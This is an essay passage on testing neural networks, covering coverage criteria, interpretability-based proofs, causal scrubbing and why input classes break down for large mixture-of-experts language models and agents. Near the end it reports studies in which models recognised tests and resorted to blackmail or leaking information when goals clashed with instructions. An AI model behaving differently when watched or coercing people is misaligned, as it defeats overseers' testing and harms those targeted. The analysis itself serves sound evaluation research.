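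The criteria were better at measuring diversity. Ren and colleagues compared a varied set of texts with sets made by repeatedly altering a small sample. Coverage ranked the sets in the expected order in 26 of 33 combinations for classification and 18 of 22 for generation. (Ren and colleagues give the total as 44 of 56, but their tables add up to 44 of 55.) They then compared 2,500 texts from one category, 5,000 from the same category, and 5,000 split between two categories. Coverage gave the expected order in 30 of 33 combinations. The order of the first two sets is close to automatic, because adding texts to a set can't lower most of these scores, so the informative comparison is between the two sets of 5,000.

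Coverage can also guide the search for errors. The program alters texts at random and keeps those that increase coverage as starting points for further changes. Out of 10,000 generated texts, the numbers that changed the model's label were:

| Guidance | Texts that changed the label |
|---|---|
| None (random changes) | 1,589 |
| Neuron coverage | 1,604 |
| Values outside the training range | 1,815 |
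| Values above the training range | 1,801 |
| All three | 2,045 |

The abstract gives the gain as 4.56 percent, but the introduction gives 3.35 percent. The results support the abstract's figure if it means percentage points. The error share rose from 15.89 to 20.45 percent, a relative increase of 29 percent. Nothing in the results matches the introduction's figure. Plain neuron coverage accounted for only 15 extra errors in 10,000 texts.

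The combined guidance took about 265 seconds, but Ren and colleagues don't report a time for random changes. As in the comparison of partition and random testing, the random method, which takes less computation per input, might have matched the guided one if given the same time to generate more inputs.

### The case for coverage

Supporters of coverage can reasonably reply that different criteria measure different things. Yan, Chen and colleagues found in *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) that structural criteria, such as neuron coverage, complement non-structural ones, which compare the network's behavior on a test with its behavior on the training data, without counting units. Ren and colleagues also recommend combining criteria, and suggest using coverage to choose varied examples to label when a company can't afford to label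 them all.

Some of the newer criteria have their own problems. NLC, for example, measures how the neurons in a layer vary together over the whole test set. In the experiments of Ren and colleagues, adding erroneous texts to the originals lowered Llama-2's NLC score on the classification tasks from 0.180 to between 0.162 and 0.177. Testers normally expect that adding tests won't make a test set less thorough. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, a critical review of NLC, argues that NLC violates this principle and that its score can depend on the order of the tests.

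I think the best use of a network's internal values in testing is Li and colleagues' sampling method, which doesn't need homogeneous classes. Suppose a hospital has thousands of scans from its own patients and wants to know how accurate a purchased network will be on them. Finding the correct label may require a biopsy, so the hospital can label only a few. With Li and colleagues' method, the hospital runs the network on all the scans, divides the range of each neuron in the last hidden layer into 20 sections, and chooses a small sample in which values fall into each section about as often as in the full collection. It then labels the sample and uses the network's accuracy on it to estimate the accuracy on all the scans.

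In most of their experiments, this required about half as many labels as random sampling for the same precision. Grouping inputs by the network's confidence in its answer worked even better on well-trained digit networks. But when they trained networks with some labels swapped, such as 8 and 0, grouping by confidence gave estimates with about three times the variance of random sampling. The method based on neuron values still worked for these networks. But it estimates an average, so even with a very precise estimate, the hospital can't tell whether the network is right about a particular unlabeled scan.

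### Warnings about unfamiliar patterns

Activation patterns can also help after testing, while a network is in use. In 2018, Cheng and colleagues proposed a monitor that records which neurons in a layer near the output are on for the training inputs of each class. When the network later assigns a new input to a class, the monitor gives a warning if the input's pattern isn't among those recorded for that class.

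Exact matching would cause too many warnings, because a full pattern often fits only one or two inputs. The monitor therefore checks a single layer and can accept patterns that differ from a recorded one in a few neurons. Accepting more differences reduces false alarms but lets more unfamiliar inputs pass without a warning.

For the five-neuron network, a monitor that had recorded only (2, 1) and (−1, −1) would give a warning for (2, −1), whose pattern is new. It would give no warning for (2, 2), although the network is wrong there too. A warning means that the earlier tests provide little evidence about the input, but the network can be wrong without one, because the monitor still relies on the assumption that inputs with the same pattern behave alike.

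### Classes from features of the input

Other researchers ignore the neurons and divide inputs by what they contain. Another 2018 proposal by Cheng and colleagues uses attributes of the situation in which a system operates, such as the weather, the type of road and the time of day for a self-driving car. This is equivalence partitioning from the specification, and its classes make sense to people. But there can be many of them, since ten attributes with three values each give 59,049 combinations. Testers may then require only that every pair of values from different attributes occurs together in some test, which takes far fewer tests but leaves most combinations untried.

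Someone has to think of the attributes, and may miss the one that causes failures. TopoMap (2025) instead groups inputs automatically. It converts them into a compact numerical form and clusters those with similar features, without looking inside the network under test. A tester can then draw tests from every group instead of repeatedly finding the same failure.

Both kinds of class can make tests more varied, but neither gives a reason to think that the network does the same thing for every member. Two photographs of a wet road at night may activate quite different neurons, and the network may be right about only one of the photographs. A pass on the first is evidence about the second only to the extent that the network has been right or wrong about such photographs together in past tests.

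### Coverage and certification

Existing standards for safety-critical systems call for a coverage figure, which gives developers a practical reason to want one. Sun and colleagues, whose work the UK Ministry of Defence partly sponsored, cite a 2019 set of safety objectives for autonomous systems under which a machine-learning algorithm should be verified with "an appropriate level of coverage". Usman and colleagues think structural criteria are more likely than others to enter certification procedures because they resemble the established criteria.

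The resemblance between neuron coverage and code coverage could mislead an assessor. In aircraft software, a line or branch that no test reaches points to a missing test, a missing requirement or code that shouldn't be there, and an engineer can read the code to find out which. Nobody can inspect an uncovered neuron to find the cause in the same way. A high coverage figure also means little without the criterion and threshold used to calculate it. On the same 10,000 images, LeNet-1 scored 100 percent under one criterion and 5.8 percent under another.

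## Input classes defined by a described mechanism in transformers

Coverage criteria record which neurons a test turns on, but not what those neurons do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study a network's weights and activations to try to work out what algorithm it uses. With such a description, a tester could put two inputs in the same class when the network applies the same algorithm to both, even if hundreds of neurons respond differently. Most of this work concerns transformers.

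### Attention

A transformer turns each token of its input into a list of numbers that also reflects the token's position. Its layers then update these lists using ordinary neurons and attention, which moves information between positions. For a given position, an attention head computes a score for that position and each earlier one. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1 by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total, a step called softmax. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then uses these weights to average information from those positions and adds the result to the given position's list. After the last layer, the list at the last position determines a score for each possible output token.

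Attention weights change smoothly with the input and never reach exactly zero. Attention therefore lacks the boundary between on and off that defines an activation pattern, so the input classes have to be defined another way.

### Proofs about the largest of four numbers

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to return the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each has one attention head and no ordinary neurons. There are 64^4 = 16,777,216 possible inputs, and each model was trained on less than 2.5 percent of them. On average, the models are right on 99.92 percent of all inputs.

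Gross and colleagues examined the model's weights and found that the head gives larger numbers more attention weight and copies each number into the output scores in proportion to that weight. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention weight by about 3.4. For the input (10, 12, 9, 11), the attention weights are about 6, 71, 2 and 21 percent, so 12 gets the highest score. Even if the other three numbers were all 11, the 12 would get 53 percent. The order of the numbers hardly matters. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but all four numbers are that small in only about one input in 7,000.

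This description doesn't prove anything yet, because the real weights deviate slightly from it. The simplest proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million inputs. A shorter proof uses the structure of attention so that one input can represent many.

On the input (20, 50, 31, 12), the model is right if it gives 50 a higher score than every other number. If we ignore the small effects of order, we can multiply the gap between a wrong number's score and the score for 50 by the softmax total, which is positive, to get a sum of four terms, one for each position. With the last number fixed, each term depends only on the number at its own position. If the 31 contributes more to the wrong answer than the 20 does, replacing the 20 with another 31 can only make the wrong answer more likely. If the 20 contributes more, the same is true of replacing the 31 with another 20. So if the model returns 50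 for both (31, 50, 31, 12) and (20, 50, 20, 12), it must also return 50 for (20, 50, 31, 12).

Gross and colleagues call these simplified inputs pure sequences. They contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other value. The proof assumes the least favorable order, so it has to check only about 180,000 combinations of the largest number, the last number, the other value and how often that value occurs.

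| Proof | Accuracy it guarantees | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 2^47 |
| Check pure sequences | 95.3% | 2^25 |
| Also group the much smaller numbers | 70.2% | 2^21 |
| Same grouping, without the rewriting described below | 34.9% | 2^21 |

Checking pure sequences takes about four million times fewer operations than running every input, and the guaranteed accuracy falls by less than five percentage points. The next proof relies on more of the description. Numbers well below the largest get so little weight that the proof treats them all alike, assuming that any one present does as much harm as the worst of them. This cuts the operations by another factor of 16, but the guarantee drops to 70.2 percent.

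Much of the loss comes from adding worst cases that can't occur together. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts that both depend on the same number y. When y is 0, the parts are 10 and 0, and when y is 1, they are 0 and 10. The sum is always 10, but a proof that takes the minimum of each part separately can guarantee only 0 + 0 = 0. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the minimums. Here, the first part becomes 10 for both values of y and the second becomes 0, so the guarantee is 10. Without this step, the guarantee for the transformers is only 34.9 percent.

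The method also works for longer inputs. With 20 numbers, there are 2^120 possible inputs, and running them all would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020. The proof based on pure sequences took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of 88.4 percent.

### A guarantee for each input

Gross and colleagues build the 95.3 percent guarantee from guarantees about individual classes of inputs. If the model is right on all the pure sequences for an input, it must be right on that input; otherwise, the proof counts the input as wrong. Someone with a new input can therefore check whether its class passed, and if it did, the model's answer is certain to be correct. Most of the remaining 4.7 percent are inputs that the model gets right but the proof can't settle. Gross and colleagues point out that the results for separate classes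 also give a bound for any other distribution of inputs, including one chosen by an adversary.

These classes meet all four conditions for a sound inference, at least if the arithmetic is exact. Gross and colleagues leave the effects of rounding to future work. However, to find the class of (20, 50, 31, 12), we have to identify its largest number, which is already the correct answer. This is harmless in a demonstration, but people use networks mainly for tasks where they can't easily work out the answer themselves. A useful proof for such a task would need classes that we can identify more easily than the answer.

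### Why small errors add up

Ignoring the effects of position, the head's possible scores form a 64-by-64 table. One pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores, is about 620 times as strong as the next strongest. Replacing the table with this pattern causes only a small error.

But calculating the table means multiplying several matrices (grids of weights), which takes time. A proof could save time by simplifying each matrix first, but it then has to allow for the worst way the resulting errors could combine. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless.

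The gap between typical and worst-case errors can be large even in simple sums. If a step adds 100 errors of size 0.01 with random signs, the total is usually around 0.1, but the worst case is 1. If this happens in four successive steps, the worst case can be 10,000 times the typical one. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a real network. Without such an explanation, a proof has to allow for the errors building up. The researchers suggest that future work might settle for arguments about the typical case.

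Across all the proofs, those that used more of the description gave weaker guarantees, because they replaced more of the actual computation with approximations. Among proofs of the same type, though, the guarantee was tighter for models that the description fitted more closely.

### Guarantees for larger networks

Gross and colleagues had to design their proofs by hand. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines a way to produce such proofs automatically. The method uses a crosscoder, a second network trained to represent the activations in many layers as combinations of a limited set of features. The researchers tried this on a language model with 33 million parameters that writes simple stories.

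They could not obtain a useful bound for the whole model. In their derivation, each layer can amplify the error it receives and then adds some of its own. If every layer amplified errors by a factor of 10 and added 0.01, the bound would grow from 0.01 after the first layer to 11.11 after the fourth. They did get informative bounds within single layers of ordinary neurons. An important source of error there is that several features usually affect the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 percent of the total size of these effects. Training the crosscoder differently raised this share to 80 percent but made its reconstruction of the activations about 20 percent worse.

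*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) shows how to prove that a circuit, a subset of a network's parts that supposedly produces a given behavior, matches the network within a small region of inputs. The method runs the network and the circuit on the same input, holds the parts outside the circuit at fixed values, and uses the solver α,β-CROWN to check that the two outputs stay close throughout the region. In experiments on image classifiers, circuits that other methods had found by testing samples stopped matching the network after tiny changes to the input.

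A circuit can match a network on every input without being the only explanation. In one example from Hadad and colleagues, a small network takes two yes-or-no inputs, x1 and x2, and returns x2. One component copies x2. Another copies x1, and a third computes whether x1 and x2 differ, so those two together also determine x2. The first component forms one circuit and the other two form a second. Both circuits match the network on every input, yet they share no components. "The inputs that the network handles by this mechanism" may therefore not pick out a single class.

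*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calculates bounds for attention that can show, for instance, that the same positions keep the largest weights throughout a neighborhood of one input. *BlockCert* (2025) proposes attaching machine-checkable certificates to descriptions of individual transformer blocks, and notes that verification tools often do not scale to modern language models. A proof of this kind holds for every input in its region, and it is easy to check whether a new input lies in that region. But the regions are small, and the proof shows that the explanation matches the network, not that the network's answer is correct.

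### Causal scrubbing

Explanations of larger networks are usually too rough to support a proof, but researchers can test them by experiment. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) does this by swapping activations. A hypothesis about what a component computes implies that certain inputs are equivalent for that component. If the hypothesis is right, replacing the component's activation on one input with its activation on an equivalent input shouldn't affect the network's performance.

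In Redwood's example, a network reads three numbers and reports whether the first or the second is greater than 3. According to the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component C doesn't matter. When the network runs on (5, 6, 7), A can use its activation from (8, 0, 4), because 5 and 8 are both greater than 3. B can use its activation from (1, 9, 2), and C can use its activation from any input. The network should still answer yes.

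The full method works backwards from the output. At each component, it picks a random input that matches the original on the property the component supposedly computes, then does the same for the components that feed into it. Components that supposedly don't matter get activations from random inputs. Redwood reports how much of the network's performance remains, on a scale where 100 percent is the original network's performance and 0 percent is its performance when the correct labels are randomly shuffled.

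Redwood tried this on a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The researchers believed that two of its attention heads check whether the sequence starts with an opening parenthesis and contains equal numbers of each kind, while a third checks that no parenthesis closes before it has opened. They also had two more detailed claims about how the heads get this information. More detailed hypotheses permit more swaps, so they have more chances to fail. The basic hypothesis scored 88 percent with one of these claims added and 84 percent with the other. With both, a single run could combine activations from up to 51 inputs, and the score fell to 72 percent.

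They also studied induction heads, which help a language model continue repeated text. If "Smith" followed "Doctor" earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Smith" after the next "Doctor". In a two-layer transformer, the usual simple explanation of these heads recovered only 35 percent of performance. The researchers then revised the explanation so that the heads could compare three consecutive tokens instead of one. With this and several other changes, it recovered 86 percent.

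It isn't clear how good these scores are. In a later comment on the post, one of the researchers said it was a mistake to assume they could interpret the scores, and wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." One author said that the negative results helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research. Another commenter replied that researchers had since used the method on other small models with some success, and that an explanation of modular arithmetic had held up well.

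### How an average hides failures

A perfect score doesn't show that the network is right on every member of a class. Suppose the numbers in Redwood's example range from 0 to 9, with every value equally likely, and component A actually checks whether the first number is greater than 4. The network is then wrong on the 4 percent of inputs where the first number is 4 and the second is at most 3.

The hypothesis puts first numbers from 4 to 9 in one class. During scrubbing, A's activation for any of these comes from a randomly chosen member of the class, which is 4 one time in six. The first number is greater than 3 and the second is at most 3 in 24 percent of inputs, and the scrubbed network is wrong in a sixth of these cases, or 4 percent of all runs. This is the same error rate as before scrubbing, so the hypothesis scores 100 percent.

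The swaps have only moved errors from some inputs to others. The original network is always wrong on (4, 0, 2) and always right on (8, 0, 2), while the scrubbed one is wrong on each a sixth of the time. If we compared the answers before and after the swaps run by run, about 7 percent would differ. Half of these would change from right to wrong and half from wrong to right, so the changes cancel in the average. The post *interpretability science* also warns about such cancellation and asks how to interpret a single number.

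False hypotheses can score well for other reasons. If two properties always occur together in the data, scrubbing can't show which of them a component detects. Redwood also describes networks in which one part applies a rule of thumb and another suppresses it where it doesn't apply. On data where the rule always applies, the second part only hurts performance, so an explanation that leaves it out can seem complete.

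Checking whether a new input belongs to one of these classes is usually easy, because the hypothesis states a property such as "the first number is greater than 3". But scrubbing doesn't establish that the network treats the new input like the rest of the class, because the result is an average over the dataset. In the example, someone who relied on that average would expect (4, 0, 2) to be as safe as (8, 0, 2).

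### Predicting which answers are correct

Another approach examines the mechanism on each new input and uses the result to predict whether the network's answer is correct. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tested this mainly on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They used five tasks:

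- **IOI:** identify which of two people receives something. In "Mary and John went to the shop, and John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary".
- **PriceTag:** decide whether a price lies between two limits.
- **RAVEL:** recall facts.
- **MMLU:** answer multiple-choice questions on many subjects.
- **UnlearnHP:** follow an instruction.

Other researchers had already worked out the mechanisms for IOI and PriceTag. For the remaining tasks, they understood the mechanism only in part.

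For IOI, the model represents whether the answer is the first or the second name. Huang and colleagues located this variable by searching for a part of the activations where swaps change the output as the description predicts. Their method builds on the theory of such swaps in Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), *Causal Abstraction*.

Their main technique, counterfactual simulation, transplants the variable from a new prompt into prompts with known answers. Suppose the model answers "Mary", the first name mentioned, on the new prompt. A known prompt says that Alice and Bob went to the shop and Alice gave something away, so the answer is normally "Bob". If the transplanted variable represents "first", the answer should change to "Alice". The more reliably this works across known prompts, the higher the score for the new one. Value probing, which needs less computation, trains a simple classifier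 to recognize the variable's possible values and uses the classifier's confidence as the score.

Huang and colleagues compared these with two kinds of baseline. One uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer. The other trains a classifier on activations, usually at the last token of the prompt, to separate right answers from wrong ones. They measured each method by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

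On prompts like those used to set up the methods, counterfactual simulation was best on only two of the five tasks. It scored 0.999 on IOI, compared with 0.935 for the model's confidence. The classifier did better on PriceTag (0.955 against 0.907), and the model's confidence did slightly better on MMLU.

The results changed when Huang and colleagues altered the prompts in ways that shouldn't affect the answers, choosing alterations that made the model less accurate. On the altered prompts, counterfactual simulation was best in 8 of 10 comparisons. The table gives six of them, each with the best setting for the model's confidence.

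| Task and change | Model accuracy before and after | Confidence | Classifier on last token | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PriceTag, different currency format | 96%, 91% | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| IOI, different language | 98%, 83% | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
| RAVEL, different language | 90%, 86% | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| RAVEL, different examples in prompt | 90%, 78% | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
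| MMLU, distracting text | 65%, 55% | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| UnlearnHP, reworded prompt | 97%, 92% | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

The classifier's AUC on PriceTag fell from 0.955 to 0.627 when only the currency format changed, so it probably relied on features specific to the original prompts. The AUC of counterfactual simulation fell only from 0.907 to 0.856. I think this is good evidence that knowing the mechanism helps predict errors on unfamiliar inputs, particularly for simple tasks whose mechanisms researchers understand well. The advantage was small on MMLU, where the questions share little beyond their multiple-choice format.

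If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.856 means that a user could set a threshold that rejects 80 percent of the wrong answers and 25 percent of the right ones. Out of 1,000 PriceTag answers with the new currency format, 90 are wrong. The user would accept about 700 answers, of which about 18 would be wrong, so the error rate would fall from 9 to 2.6 percent. The user couldn't tell from the scores which 18 were wrong.

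Anyone with access to the model's activations can calculate these scores for a new input without knowing the correct answer, although counterfactual simulation needs an extra run for each known prompt. Each score measures how closely the input resembles those that the mechanism handles well. It doesn't place the input in a class, and its link to correctness is a correlation observed on test data.

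The basic form of counterfactual simulation also compares the transplanted result with the model's own answer on the new input, because the correct answer is unknown. If the model firmly represented "second" for the prompt about Mary and John, and so answered "John", the transplant would work reliably and the wrong answer would score highly. The near-perfect results on IOI suggest that such errors were rare in these tests. Huang and colleagues also found variables in early layers that strongly affect the output but predict correctness poorly. They think the model computes these variables easily whether or not its final answer is right, so an early part of the mechanism can work as described on an input that the model still gets wrong.

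## Large language models: which conditions fail

Researchers have described mechanisms in detail mainly for small networks and narrow tasks. We can apply the four conditions to a current full-sized language model to see what prevents the same inference there. Faster computers or better engineering could remove only some of the obstacles.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro, described in *DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek-AI, 2026), is a suitable example. It has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and can read texts of up to a million tokens. DeepSeek has published the weights, so anyone can examine them.

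### One formula for every prompt

A simpler model, which uses all its parameters for every token, shows the basic difficulty. It scores the possible next tokens in one pass through its layers, and it carries out the same steps for every prompt of a given length. King observed that a program without branches needs only one symbolic run, so one such run would cover every prompt of that length.

The result would be a formula for the score of each possible next token. King's formula for SUM was useful because it simplified to a + b + c, but no comparable simplification is known for a network's formula. A model with 8 billion parameters performs roughly 8 billion multiplications per token, and the formula contains all of them. The formula only restates the network, so evaluating it for a prompt takes as much computation as running the model.

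The class "all prompts of ten tokens" therefore meets three conditions. Anyone can count the tokens, the class is enormous, and its members share one computation, which we know in the sense that we have every weight. But the model answers some of these prompts correctly and others wrongly. The differences in behavior come from stored numbers, as in the Pentium's division circuit. Nobody has proved that a shorter formula for some useful group of prompts is impossible, so the obstacle may only be scale.

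### Smooth functions have no borders

For ReLU networks, testers could split the single path into classes by recording which neurons were on. Many current language models use smooth functions instead of ReLU. The models that Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examine in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* use SiLU, which turns a total x into x/(1 + e^−x), so 2 becomes 1.76, 0.1 becomes 0.052, −0.1 becomes −0.048 and −2 becomes −0.24. One formula covers every total and the neuron never switches off, so SiLU has no on/off border that could separate classes, and neither does softmax attention.

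A tester could still call a SiLU neuron "on" when its total is positive, but the full pattern of on and off neurons would show only the signs of the totals. It wouldn't reduce the whole network to linear formulas, as it does with ReLUs, so prompts with the same pattern share no simpler computation than prompts in general, however fast the tester's computer is.

Another idea is to group prompts that the model processes in a similar enough way. Suppose a model has to name the sender of an email that mentions two people, and one attention head copies whichever name gets more of its attention:

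| Email | Weight on the sender | Weight on the other person | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.58 | 0.42 | right |
| B | 0.52 | 0.48 | right |
| C | 0.46 | 0.54 | wrong |

Suppose two emails count as similar if their weights on the sender differ by at most 0.08. Then A is similar to B and B to C, but A is not similar to C. As with numbers that differ by at most 2, the relation is not transitive, so it does not partition the emails. If the tester joins all similar emails anyway, A and C end up in the same class, and with enough emails in between, all emails end up in a single class. Similar processing can also lead to different answers, as it does for B and C.

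Fixed cutoffs would restore a partition. A cutoff at 0.5 gives homogeneous classes here, but we can choose it only because we know what the head does. Cutoffs at 0.45 and 0.55 would separate A from B and put B with C.

The tester could also skip the partition and prove that the answer stays the same throughout a region around each tested prompt. These regions can overlap. However, solvers can handle only small regions, and text changes by whole tokens. Replacing one word may move the network's internal representation outside the region, so the proof could cover infinitely many points but only one actual prompt.

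### Each chosen token is a branch

A language model does branch when it writes. It chooses a token, adds it to the text and runs again on the longer text. If the software always picks the highest-scoring token, the choice works like an IF statement with one branch for every token in the vocabulary. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000^100, or about 10^470, possible answers of 100 tokens.

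The path condition for a continuation is that each of its tokens had the highest score when the model chose it. All prompts that satisfy this condition form a class and get the same answer, word for word. The class can be large for short answers, but hardly any two prompts will share a long answer. Many questions lead to "Paris", which is correct for the capital of France but would be wrong for the capital of Australia. To learn whether a new question belongs to the class, we have to run the model, and then we still need to know the right answer.

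### Routing between experts

Many current models also branch within a single run through the layers. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many groups of neurons, called experts, and a small component called a router chooses a few of them for each token. If each of 32 layers has 8 experts and the router picks 2, each layer has 28 possible pairs and one token has 28^32, or about 2 × 10^46, possible routes.

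DeepSeek-V4-Pro allows far more routes. The reference page *DeepSeek V4 Pro* says that each token uses six of a layer's 384 experts, along with one that every token uses. Another reference page, *DeepSeek V4*, lists 61 layers. In the first three, a fixed table determines the experts, which NVIDIA's *DeepSeek V4* describes as a mapping from the vocabulary to the experts. The route through these layers depends only on the token, so it is easy to find. Each of the other 58 layers has about 4.3 trillion possible choices of experts, which makes about 10^733 routes for a single token. This is an upper limit, and most of these routes probably never occur.

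The model's attention also selects which parts of the text to use. Some layers compress every four tokens into one entry, then use only the 1,024 highest-scoring entries and the most recent tokens. In a text of a million tokens, there are 250,000 entries, so for one token in one layer there are more than 10^2,800 ways to choose 1,024 of them. A later model, described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), reuses some selections in several layers and restricts some later choices to candidates that an earlier step selected. Its designers did this to save computation, but it also reduces the number of possible combinations.

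These are real branches, and each has an exact condition, such as "expert 17 is among the six with the highest scores". Anyone with the weights can check a token's route, although finding its experts in layer 40 requires running the first 39 layers. There are too many routes to test each one. Showing that many routes are equivalent could reduce the number of tests, but only if prompts with the same route already behaved alike.

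### Would the same route mean the same behavior?

Two tokens can use the same experts in different proportions. The router might weight two experts at 90 and 10 percent for one token and at 55 and 45 percent for another. Each expert is also a smooth network, so the computation along a fixed route still isn't a simple formula.

A shared route might still indicate the same kind of processing. Researchers disagree about whether experts specialize in subjects or mainly respond to particular tokens. Zhou and colleagues studied this in six models, using chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese text and code. They scored each neuron by the size of its contribution to the layer's output, taking the router's weights into account. For each kind of text, they selected the top 6.25 percent of neurons in every layer.

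Two samples of the same kind of text shared 58 to 74 percent of these neurons. Samples of different kinds shared 15 to 24 percent, compared with about 6 percent for neurons chosen at random. Part of the overlap arises because similar texts use the same experts. To measure this part, Zhou and colleagues chose neurons at random within each expert, keeping the number per expert the same. The actual overlap was 22 to 40 percentage points higher than in this random selection, so similar texts also tend to use the same neurons within those experts.

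Routes carry some information about the subject. For a given kind of text, between 13 and 23 percent of experts held a disproportionate share of the neurons specific to it. These experts received 4 to 26 percentage points more of the routed tokens from that kind of text than from others. But the same expert usually processes text on several subjects, so a medical text and a computer program can both pass through it and depend on different neurons there.

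The comparison also uses samples of 64 documents, so it provides little evidence about whether the model processes two individual prompts with the same route in the same way. Even if it did, the model could use its usual medical neurons for both a correct diagnosis and a wrong one.

### Different answers to the same prompt

A model may not follow the same path or give the same answer even when a prompt is repeated. In an experiment described in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B, a mixture-of-experts model. The software always chose the highest-scoring token, so the answers should have been identical, but there were 80 different ones, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers matched for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens,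 New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1000, 4, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, each 4 disappears in the rounding and the total is 1000. If it adds the numbers in pairs, it gets 1000 and 8, adds these to get 1008, and rounds to 1010. A server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and the way the software splits up its sums depends on the size of the batch. A user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

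Such differences are usually tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher, and the model then continues from different text. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) ran 350 requests one at a time through an 8-billion-parameter model, then repeated them with varying batches. Answers to the same request typically matched for hundreds of tokens before the first difference, after which most soon had little in common. In principle, such tiny differences could also change a token's route when two experts are nearly tied.

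Other people's requests are therefore part of the input, although the user can't see them. To extend a result from one prompt to another, someone has to hold their influence fixed. Thinking Machines Lab did so by making the software add numbers in the same order for every batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds with an improved version of this fix and 26 seconds without it. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on this work. *DeepSeek-V4* also includes calculation routines that give the same results for every batch size.

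The slowdown can be worse. Gond and colleagues found that when one of eleven simultaneous requests needed a reproducible answer, SGLang used the slower routines for all eleven, and its output fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second. Their system generates tokens with the usual fast routines, checks them in blocks of fixed size, and discards everything after the first mismatch. More than half the requests needed no correction.

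Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, avoid the separate check. Their system reads each prompt on its own and then pads every batch to 256 places with dummy entries, so the software always splits the sums in the same way. This produced 15 to 324 percent more output than the slower routines. They prove that a request gets the same answer whatever other requests the server is handling. Like King's proof for POWER, theirs shows that two runs start in the same state and that each further token preserves the agreement. Their experimental check covers only 32 prompts for each of three models and at most eight tokens per answer. The guarantee holds only if the weights, hardware, software and configuration stay the same.

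Engineers can therefore eliminate nondeterminism, though this makes the software somewhat slower. If the software chooses tokens at random, the tester also has to use the same random numbers in every run. The answers will then be reproducible, but they may still be wrong.

### An agent's input includes its surroundings

An agent is a language model that can use tools, for example to run commands, read websites or send messages. The software adds each tool's result to the text, and the model continues from there. These results are part of the input, and so is anything that affects them.

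Suppose a company tests an agent with the instruction "delete the old backups", using a folder in which every old backup has a newer copy. The agent deletes the old files and passes. In a customer's folder, the old file may be the only copy. The two inputs then belong in different classes despite sharing an instruction, because the agent should delete the file only in the first case. To place a new case in a class, the tester would need to know the contents of the folder, the agent's permissions and perhaps what other programs are doing at the time. Cadar and colleagues could model about 40 operating-system calls for KLEE, but an agent that browses the web can receive almost any text in response to its actions.

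The agent's actions also affect its later inputs, so a small difference early in a task can make them quite different an hour later. Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, list this compounding as one of four reasons behavioral tests are insufficient for agents. The others are the range of actions that tools make possible, the difficulty of tracing an outcome to one of several agents, and models' ability to recognize a test.

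If a model recognizes tests, recording more of the surroundings may not be enough to predict its behavior in real use. A test and a real task could match in every respect that the tester thought of, and the model could still respond to some sign that one of them is a test. Seth and Sankarapu cite experiments in which models from several companies resorted to blackmail or leaked information when their goals conflicted with their instructions, and in which the models distinguished tests from real use. If behavior depends on that distinction, passing a test is poor evidence of how a model will behave in real use, however closely the tasks resemble each other.

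### No complete specification

The tester put the numbers from 1 to 99 in one class because someone had decided that the program should treat them alike, and a programmer had presumably written a condition to do that. The programmer could have made a mistake, but the class at least reflected an intention. Training adjusts a language model's weights, first to predict text and then to produce responses that score well. No programmer chose a range of prompts for the model to process in the same way. The competent programmer hypothesis, which says that a program is correct or close to a correct one, also has no obvious counterpart for language models.

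Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, contrast AI systems with aircraft and nuclear plants, whose engineers work to precise specifications. The developers of an AI system discover many of its abilities only after training. They may also lack a reliable source of correct answers. In that case, they often argue that the system is no worse than the people or software it replaces, although nobody ever certified those. Lee and colleagues add that a company building on another firm's model may not control when the model changes. Any input class based on the model's internal workings would need to be checked again after such a change.

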